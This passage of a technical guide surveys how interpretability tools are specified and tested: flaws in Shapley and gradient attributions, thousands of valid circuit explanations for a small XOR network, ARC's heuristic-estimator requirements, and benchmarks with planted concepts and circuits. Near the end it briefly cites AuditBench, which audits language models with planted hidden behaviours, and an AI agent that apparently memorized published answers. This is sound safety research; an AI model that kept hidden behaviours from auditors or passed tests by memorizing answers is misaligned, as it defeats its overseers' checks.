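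Because specificity and sensitivity describe the worst case, the theorem does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider models of the form ax² − x at an input of 1, with a drawn from a standard bell curve. They report that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of these models. That range is right for baselines that average 0, but the signs differ much less often when the baseline is close to the input. For example, a fixed baseline of 0.8 also meets their stated conditions, yet the signs differ in only about 2% of the models.

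Their experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten small networks on each and computed attributions for 20 test cases. They tested whether the attributions could show if higher values of an input gave a higher average output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. To find the correct answers, they varied the input by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tables. On images, where each input was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing.

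Trying the change directly is more reliable. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and an engineer wants to know whether raising an input by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more. If it can, at least a fifth of the possible increases have some effect, so a dozen random tries have about a 93% chance of finding one. The number of tries needed rises steeply when several inputs change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar test needs roughly 20,000 runs of the model.

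Efficiency causes no such problem if the baseline matches the change the reader has in mind, because the attribution is then exactly the effect of that change. The insurance example's comparison with a young driver of a less powerful car is one such case.

Bilodeau and colleagues also criticize a study of clinical trials for concluding that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured benefit when its Shapley value was close to zero. The theorem doesn't directly cover this case, because a criterion is either applied or removed and so has no interval of values. The inference is still unsafe, because positive and negative effects can cancel, as they did for 2ab − a.

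### When sufficiency and average effect disagree

Two reasonable requirements can also conflict because they describe importance differently. Suppose a lender approves a loan only if income is high (a = 1) and debts are low (b = 1). The lender refuses an applicant with low income and low debts, so the output is 0. Let v(S) be the average output when the inputs in S keep their values and all combinations of the others are equally likely. Then v(none) = 1/4, v(a) = 0, v(b) = 1/2 and v(ab) = 0. The Shapley values are −3/8 for income and +1/8 for debts.

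Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to results like this. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, which is a group of inputs whose values guarantee the output and from which no input can be removed. Low income guarantees a refusal whatever the debts are, so the debts are irrelevant here. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that an input should get zero if and only if it is irrelevant. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) checks whether Shapley values meet this requirement for all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs.

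| Problem | Functions with the problem | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input gets a nonzero Shapley value | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant input ranks above a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% |
| A relevant input gets zero | 7,800 | 11.90% |

The shares count a function even if the problem arises in only one of its 16 possible cases, so they overstate how often a reader would meet it. But the problems also occur in larger functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of inputs from four up, there is a function for which a relevant input gets a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value in the same case.

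A defender of SHAP can reply that +1/8 correctly shows that the low debts counted in the applicant's favour, because learning about them raises the expected chance of approval from 1/4 to 1/2. That reply is fair if readers know what the number means, but it doesn't help an applicant who takes every nonzero entry as a reason for the refusal.

The Shapley axioms can meet Huang and Marques-Silva's requirement if we change v. Let v(S) be 1 if the values in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. Income then gets 1 and debts get 0. An irrelevant input never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so the dummy axiom gives it zero. A relevant input does so at least once, so it gets a positive score. However, the report no longer shows whether low debts helped or hurt.

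### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Requirements for circuits often have the opposite problem, because too many explanations meet them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. Their main example is a network that computes XOR from two inputs through two hidden layers of three units each.

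They tested two strategies. In the first, a researcher finds circuits that still reproduce every output after the rest of the network is deleted, then interprets each unit as a logic gate. In the second, the researcher starts with an algorithm, such as "OR but not AND", and looks for units that carry its intermediate values. To check a match, the researcher replaces those values with ones from another input, in both the algorithm and the network, and compares the outputs.

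The search that started from circuits found 85 that made no errors. These had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The search that started from algorithms covered only two. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto its units.

A single unit can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The unit computes OR if the cutoff is 0.3 and AND if it is 0.7. The activations alone don't determine which cutoff is right, and the next layer may use both distinctions.

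As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

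Some of this variety comes from weak requirements. The circuit test, for example, allows superfluous parts. It accepts three circuits in the complaint classifier, while Wang and colleagues' completeness and minimality requirements together leave one. However, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their networks. They suggest stricter criteria that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out. Their networks were tiny, and nobody has shown whether the problem is as severe in large language models.

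"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 45,543 interpretations of a small network trained to compute XOR, and questions whether a unique explanation is always necessary. Someone who only wants to predict the network's outputs can use any of these interpretations. An engineer who plans to edit one unit can't, because an interpretation that treats the unit as an OR gate may predict a different result from one that treats it as an AND gate. The engineer's specification should therefore require the explanation to predict the effects of the planned edits.

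### Requirements for an estimator nobody had built

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wrote a list of requirements for a tool before any known algorithm met them. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls the tool a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity, such as how often a network produces a dangerous output, together with arguments about that quantity, and returns a best guess of its value. Unlike a proof checker, it always gives an answer, and later arguments can change that answer.

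The estimator treats events as independent until an argument shows otherwise. If two alarms each go off on 1% of inputs, it estimates that both go off on 0.01%. An argument that the same part triggers both alarms would raise the estimate towards 1%.

The list had six properties, two of which ARC could state only informally:

- The estimate for a constant is that constant.
- The estimate for a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the estimates.
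- Given a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate is at least 0.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing (informal).
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate for their product is the product of their estimates (informal).

The list of requirements could rule out some candidates immediately. One candidate returned the midpoint of whatever bounds someone had proved. For two unknown quantities that are each 0 or 1, it can give a probability of 1/2 to each of the four combinations. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur.

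Christiano and colleagues deliberately left out a seventh property, that a valid argument never makes an estimate worse. Even an ideal reasoner would fail to meet this requirement. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error grows from 1 to 2.

Two years later, ARC revised the list. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One formal version is

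G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

where G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given the arguments Π, and Π′ contains only some of those arguments. An estimator that has seen Π′ should expect the remaining arguments to leave its estimate unchanged on average. But an estimator might satisfy the equation by recognizing expressions of this form and copying the required answer, without reasoning any better.

ARC therefore tried a version called accuracy, which requires errors to average zero over a chosen set of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple estimates. It tested this on the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant except that every term is added. A regression that combined three simple estimates was accurate, but it sometimes gave a negative answer for matrices with no negative entries, whose permanent can't be negative. A more natural formula avoided negative answers but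 wasn't accurate. The choice of problems to average over was also arbitrary, so Christiano and colleagues gave up on accuracy as a substitute.

They also describe an algorithm that estimates how often a logical circuit outputs 1 and satisfies the second and third properties on the original list. Uninformative arguments change its estimates, so those two properties are too weak by themselves. In 2024 ARC was still looking for a property that would exclude such algorithms.

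ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a more measurable goal. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs. ARC asks for an estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling in the same amount of time. Within the time that 1/ε² runs take, it must produce an estimate whose expected squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output. It must work from the network's structure, with the help of a short explanation.

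The first wording had a loophole that let the explanation contain the answer, which the estimator could then copy. ARC's revised version adds a second, randomly chosen input and measures the average error over its possible values, so a short explanation can't list the answers for all of them.

ARC credits most of its progress in 2025 to the new goal. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) then met it for wide, plain layered networks with random weights, both in theory and in experiments. Trained networks are harder because the estimator must account for what they have learned. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that kind. The requirement to reason from structure also lacks a clear definition. As a working rule, the estimator must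 never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles the behaviour it has examined.

ARC's experience supports writing requirements early and expecting to change them. Its original requirements ruled out bad candidates but gave no way to measure how close a partial solution had come. The requirement based on a comparison with sampling provided that measure, and it could be met for one class of networks at a time.

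### Ways out of an impossible list

If the requirements can't all be met, the simplest fix is to drop one that the reader doesn't need. The loan applicant doesn't need attributions that add up, so a tool that tests changes to the application can ignore that requirement, which is called efficiency. Efficiency still matters for an itemized surcharge, because the items have to add up to the total.

A team can instead keep all the requirements but apply them to fewer models. For example, it could allow people to use attributions as advice only if the model's output follows a nearly straight line from the baseline to just beyond the current input. The loan model whose output rises to 1.5 and then falls to 1 would fail that check. Someone has to run the check on each model, and the tool needs another response for models that fail.

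If several reports remain valid, the tool can return all of them or declare a tie. This works when there are only a few, as with a pair of correlated inputs or the complaint classifier's two smallest circuits, but nobody can use a list of 45,543 interpretations. The tool could instead report only what the valid reports have in common, but that may be nothing, as it would be for those two circuits.

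The tool can also decline to answer, as it should when asked which of two identical inputs predicts the outcome. The specification then has to limit how often the tool may decline, because otherwise it could avoid errors by never answering. For the loan applicant, the specification could read: "Report whether lowering the requested amount by up to 20% raises the score, lowers it, or does both at different points. Decline only if the model can't be run on the changed application, and on no more than 2% of applications."

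## Turning the requirements into tests with known answers

To turn a requirement into a test, a team needs a case with a known answer, the output the tool must give, and a pass mark. The complaint classifier can be one such case. For the engineer who wants to disable the complaint flag, the required output is "units 1 and 2", and any other answer counts as a failure.

The team should choose the pass mark before running any tool. As *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out, a researcher whose claim misses a mark set in advance can't quietly replace it with a weaker claim. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, set its marks in advance for every model it tested. It recorded six predictions and the number each had to reach, then locked the record in version control before looking at the held-out data. The paper reports the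 misses along with the passes.

### Networks with weights set by hand

One way to get a known answer is to design data in which certain objects determine the label, then train a network on it. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows why this can fail. Its pictures had relevant objects both at the centre and at the edge, but a trained network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An attribution that gave the central objects no credit would have been correct, yet a test based on the design of the data would have marked it wrong.

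They therefore set the network's weights by hand as well. Their main network receives an image of coloured patches on a plain background and reports which patch colour covers the most pixels. To recognize a colour, it checks whether the red, green and blue values each equal a particular whole number N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x))

Here I_{>i}(x) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The result is 1 only when x equals N. Another unit adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if all three values match. The network then counts matching pixels, so every pixel in a patch is equally relevant and the background is irrelevant.

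Zhang and colleagues compared each attribution with the relevant pixels and set the pass mark at an F1 score of 0.5. Several methods passed or failed depending on how the researchers used them.

| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | With the true background colour as the baseline | With a black baseline |
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks | When the sign of each attribution didn't count | When positive or negative attributions had to be correct separately |
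| LIME, which scores whole regions of an image | With regions drawn by the segmentation model SAM | With regions drawn by an older method, Felzenszwalb segmentation |

The true background was a very dark grey (20 out of 255 for each colour), so even a small error in the baseline made integrated gradients fail. A method that fails on such a simple network can't be reliable for networks in general, and even if it passes, it may still fail on a trained network. The test also covers only image networks without attention heads.

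The same set-up can also evaluate other tests of attribution methods. A common test, called insertion, adds pixels in order of their attributions and records how the output changes. Zhang and colleagues modified their network to respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. The correlation between insertion's ranking of attribution methods and the true ranking then fell from 0.42 to 0.02. This problem with altered images led Sundararajan and colleagues to start from axioms.

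### Planted concepts

To test dictionaries, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activations directly, without a network:

a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of concept i, cᵢ is its strength (0 if the concept is absent), and b is a constant. The standard version has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, so their directions must overlap, a condition called superposition. About 34 concepts are active at a time. The generator plants correlation by drawing correlated random numbers and activating each concept whose number exceeds a threshold. It plants hierarchy by arranging 10,880 of the concepts in 128 trees. A child can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together.

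This design requires a tool to report both a specific concept and the broader one it belongs to. Whenever "dog" is active, so is "animal", and an SAE that reports only "dog" scores lower. A team that wants only "dog" reported would need a different set of correct answers.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has concepts. They measure reconstruction and two kinds of recovery. The F1 score shows whether each latent is active when its best-matching concept is. The MCC pairs latents with concepts and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. Mueller and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, which correlates activations with labels.

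Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 among the SAEs, about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Probes trained with labels averaged 0.974. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but recovered the concepts poorly. When the researchers used fewer dimensions, which increased the overlap between concept directions, these SAEs got better at reconstruction and worse at recovering the concepts. A team that chose by reconstruction error would therefore choose the wrong design. These failures can't be due to concepts stored in some other form, because every planted concept is a direction, which is what SAEs are designed to find.

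In Plascencia's September 2026 study, none of the 200 SAEs recovered all 256 planted concepts. Plascencia had defined recovery and merged latents in advance. Recovery required a separate latent for every concept, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A merged latent had to lie within 0.05 of a combination of two concepts and have a similarity of at most 0.9 with either one. Plascencia also tested the code that applied these definitions, using nine cases designed to make it give wrong results.

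The typical concept's closest latent had an average similarity of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting. Going from 256 to 512 latents helped most, but raised the share of concepts with a match only from 0.1% to 3.6%. Training for twice as long made almost no difference in the one setting where it was tested. Nesting concepts inside one another also had little effect, but the design made nested children much rarer, so the results don't separate the effect of nesting from the effect of rarity.

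The two benchmarks differ in the density of active concepts. Plascencia's data have up to about eight in 64 dimensions, or one for every eight dimensions, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's have one for every 23. Plascencia lists this density, the basic SAE design and the strict criteria as possible reasons why earlier small studies had better results. Nobody knows the density in a real language model, so a specification should require tests at several densities.

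### Planted circuits

Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used for language models. The circuit is then known, but the weights don't resemble those of a trained network. *InterpBench* (2024) reduces this difference by training transformers to carry out the same programs with the same parts. It contains 85 of these transformers and another with a simplified version of the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences.

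Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, built 30 more candidates in the same way and kept the eight that passed a check. They used planted circuits to train a network that predicts which connections belong to a circuit, then tested it on 16 held-out cases. Its median AUROC, roughly the chance that a connection in the circuit scores higher than one outside it, was 0.946. They know of no established way to find a unique or provably correct circuit in a real transformer, so planted circuits remain the only ones whose correct answer is certain.

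*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) plants a different circuit in each of two transformers that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One uses a single joint rule, and the other combines separate checks of the previous and current letters. Their outputs agree on all 30 sequences of one to four letters. The two networks must get different reports from a tool that explains the mechanism and the same report from one that explains the function.

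Researchers can also use known circuits to find faults in the scores they use to judge tools. Geng and colleagues edited known circuits to produce pairs of equal size, then checked which circuit more often gave the full network's answer on new prompts. On ten *InterpBench* tasks, the usual faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs when the replacement values came from resampling. With zero ablation, the error rate reached 70% on two tasks. The check on new prompts always used resampling. This puts scores based on zero ablation at a disadvantage, but it can't explain the errors under resampling.

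Measures for SAEs have similar faults. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite. When the test removed 500 latents, two measures of how selectively an SAE can remove a concept fell as the SAEs received more training. When it removed 50, one of these measures varied across random seeds for the same SAE, with a standard deviation of 23% of the mean. For tests on planted data, Chanin included a perfect dictionary and several deliberately broken ones as controls. A team can add such controls to any test before using it. If the perfect tool fails or a broken one passes, the team has to repair the test.

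### Axioms for an account of a whole network

Researchers don't have a known correct account of a real network, but they can still compare a proposed account with the network step by step. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four axioms for this comparison. It divides the network t into components t₁, …, tₙ and the account h into matching steps h₁, …, hₙ. A function αᵢ translates the activations after component i into the account's terms, and γᵢ translates back. Each equation in the table must hold for every i on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. The subscript ≤i means the first i steps, and >i means the rest.

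| Axiom | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(t≤ᵢ(x)) = h≤ᵢ(α₀(x)) | After i steps, the account and the network are in the same state |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(t≤ᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t≤ᵢ₋₁(x))) | Step i predicts the network's next state from its actual previous state |
| Prefix replaceability | t(x) = t>ᵢ(γᵢ(h≤ᵢ(α₀(x)))) | The account can replace the first i components without changing the output |
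| Component replaceability | t(x) = t>ᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t≤ᵢ₋₁(x))))) | Step i can replace component i without changing the output |

The prefix axioms are needed because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole account could be wrong on as many as 50%.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer trained to solve 2-SAT problems. Each problem has ten conditions, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", and up to five variables. The network predicts whether all the conditions can hold at once, and it was right 99.76% of the time. In the proposed account, the network's first block reads the list of conditions. In the second block, 34 units each check whether certain assignments of true and false satisfy the whole list, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these units is active.

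They wrote two descriptions of what the 34 units do. In the simple one, a unit is active if at least one assignment from a set works. The detailed one uses a decision tree for each unit, so some assignments can make the unit less active. The table gives ε as an upper 95% confidence bound.

| Measure for the 34 units | Simple version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas on which the account gets the units' states wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
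| Formulas on which using the account in place of the network's own steps changes the answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple version predicts the units less well but preserves the answers better. Someone who checked only the outputs would therefore choose the simple version, even though it is more often wrong about what happens inside the network.

The results also depend on the translations and on the definition of "the same state". When a unit is active in the account, γ sets it to 2, although α counts anything above 0.5 as active. Without this amplification, replacing the units changes the answer on up to 13.5% of formulas for the simple version and 24.9% for the detailed one. For the first block, ε is 0.849 if the order of the two halves of a condition counts and 0.0000374 if it doesn't. A specification that uses these axioms should therefore fix the translations and the definition of "the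 same state" before anyone checks the account.

Even a perfect result doesn't rule out redundancy. Suppose an account of the complaint classifier describes only unit 1. Its α reads unit 1, and its γ sets unit 1 to 0.9 for a complaint and every other unit to 0. All four axioms then hold with no errors, even though the account omits the backup. An engineer who plans to disable the flag needs a separate test for backups.

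### A reporting checklist for attribution

The correct attribution depends on the baseline, as the failure with a black background showed. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of small tests for attribution methods, therefore derives its correct answers relative to a stated baseline. Sarpong and Commey extend this idea to other assumptions in a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. Their framework has five choices:

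- Value function: what does it mean for an input to be missing?
- Reference: what does the method compare the input with?
- Path: along what route from the baseline to the input does the method add up gradients?
- Perturbation distribution: which altered inputs count as close to the original?
- Conservation rule: what quantity does the method preserve as it passes credit back through the network?

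Only some of these apply to any one method. Sarpong and Commey want studies to report the relevant choices together with the scores, because the scores are meaningless without them. They wrote the checklist for papers that report or rely on attributions, but a team can answer the same questions in a specification. The team can then use the answers to trace why two tools disagree, but not to tell which choice suits the user.

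### An example specification

Suppose a team wants a tool that says which concepts in a prompt drove a language model's refusal. Its specification could begin like this:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| User and decision | An engineer decides which training examples to change after the model refuses a harmless request |
| Question | Which listed concepts in this prompt caused the refusal, alone or together? |
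| Strength of claim | Causal (level 5): editing the reported concepts must change the behaviour |
| Concepts | A fixed list of 200, with parents and children marked |
| Baseline | 20 rewrites of the prompt that replace the concepts under test with harmless ones |
| Value function | v(S) is the share of rewrites the model refuses when only the concepts in S remain |
| Output | One concept, or several joined by "either is enough" or "all are needed" |
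| Declining to answer | At most 2% of real refusals; always a miss in a planted test |
| Test on the real model | On 200 refusals, replacing all the reported concepts must end at least 90%; replacing as many other concepts may end at most 10% |
| Comparison | The tool must find the planted cause more often than a language model that sees only the prompt |

Each ambiguous case has its own planted test. Weapons, drugs and anger are only examples, and the concepts should vary from one network to the next.

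| Case | Required output | Planted test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | "Weapons or drugs; either is enough" | 60 networks that refuse if either concept is present and 60 that refuse only if both are; the prompts contain both | No misses in either group |
| Correlation | The concept the network uses, with no credit for the other | 60 networks that refuse weapons and ignore anger, and 60 that do the reverse; in 95% of the prompts used to set up the tool, both concepts are present or both are absent | No misses in either group |
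| Hierarchy | The broadest concept that the refusal rule covers | 60 networks that refuse all weapons and 60 that refuse only rifles; the prompts mention rifles | No misses in either group |

The second group in each row prevents a tool from passing by always giving the same kind of answer. Under the hierarchy requirement, a tool must report the broadest concept because the engineer needs to know which other requests the model will refuse. A tool can test this by replacing "rifle" with another weapon.

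The team could use *InterpBench*'s method to build the networks from written rules and check each rule on every combination of concepts. The plan needs 360 networks, about four times as many as *InterpBench* contains, so a team with less money might start with the 60 OR gates.

The planted prompts should include pairs that differ by an insertion and pairs that differ by a removal. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) made known edits to 100 pairs of texts and tested whether SHAP could identify the SAE latents the edits affected. SHAP's AUROC was 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 for removals, where guessing gives 0.5, so a test that used only insertions would have missed the failure.

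### How many planted cases are enough

If a tool misses each OR gate with probability p, its chance of no misses in 60 independent gates is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

No misses in 60 tests therefore gives an upper bound of about 5% on the miss rate, with 95% confidence. Plascencia uses the same formula to get bounds of 13.9% for no events in 20 runs and 1.5% for none in 200. A single miss in 60 tests would raise the bound to about 7.7%.

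The gates have to be independent, because sixty prompts given to one network might all succeed for the same reason and could then count as little more than one case. The bound also applies only to networks built the same way as the planted ones.

Requiring zero misses will often reject a good tool. A tool that misses 0.5% of cases has a 74% chance of passing one group of 60 cases, but only a 16% chance of passing all six groups. If the team instead allows one miss in a group of 93, the bound on the miss rate is still 5%, and the chances rise to 92% for one group and 61% for all six. The team must choose between these rules before it sees any results.

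### How a pass can mislead

Planted cases may not resemble real networks, a concern that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes about synthetic circuits. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark provides some reassurance because it reproduces several patterns from real language models, such as good reconstruction with poor recovery. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how many concepts a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that real networks may have properties nobody thought to plant. In the example specification, one sign of this mismatch would be a tool that passes the planted tests but names concepts whose removal doesn't end real refusals. Another would be a miss rate that changes sharply with a setting that nobody can measure in a real model, such as the number of active concepts.

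Developers may also tune a tool to the tests, even without meaning to. A tool that misses 5% of OR gates has a 4.6% chance of passing a group of 60. But a developer who tries 20 such tools, each on a fresh group, has a 61% chance that at least one passes.

Tools based on language models may have memorized the answers to a test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent explain the parts of six published circuits. Its explanations seemed competitive with those of human experts. But the model behind it, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorized at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Researchers had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous word, but in 150 other texts it attended most to the previous word only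 42% of the time.

A tool tuned to the first set of cases would score lower on new ones, so someone other than the developer should build a second set after the tool is finished, preferably by a different method. Tan and colleagues' 16 held-back circuits can't fully serve this purpose, because most were built the same way as the training cases. The team can detect guessing by giving the tool the same prompt with two networks that follow different refusal rules. A tool that guesses from the prompt will give the same report for both.

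A tool that passes a test may also fail on larger models or in practical use. *AuditBench* (2026) tested tools on 56 language models with hidden behaviours. Some tools that did well on their own did not improve an AI investigator's results when it used them. The investigator did best with tools that needed only the model's inputs and outputs.

The team can check for problems with scale by repeating the planted tests on networks of several sizes. If the tool missed 0, 2 and then 6 of 60 gates as the networks grew, the team would have no reason to trust it on a model a hundred times larger. Planting new rules in the largest models may cost too much, but the team can still replace the reported concepts in real prompts and count how often the model stops refusing. The team should repeat that test for every new model, because earlier results may no longer hold.
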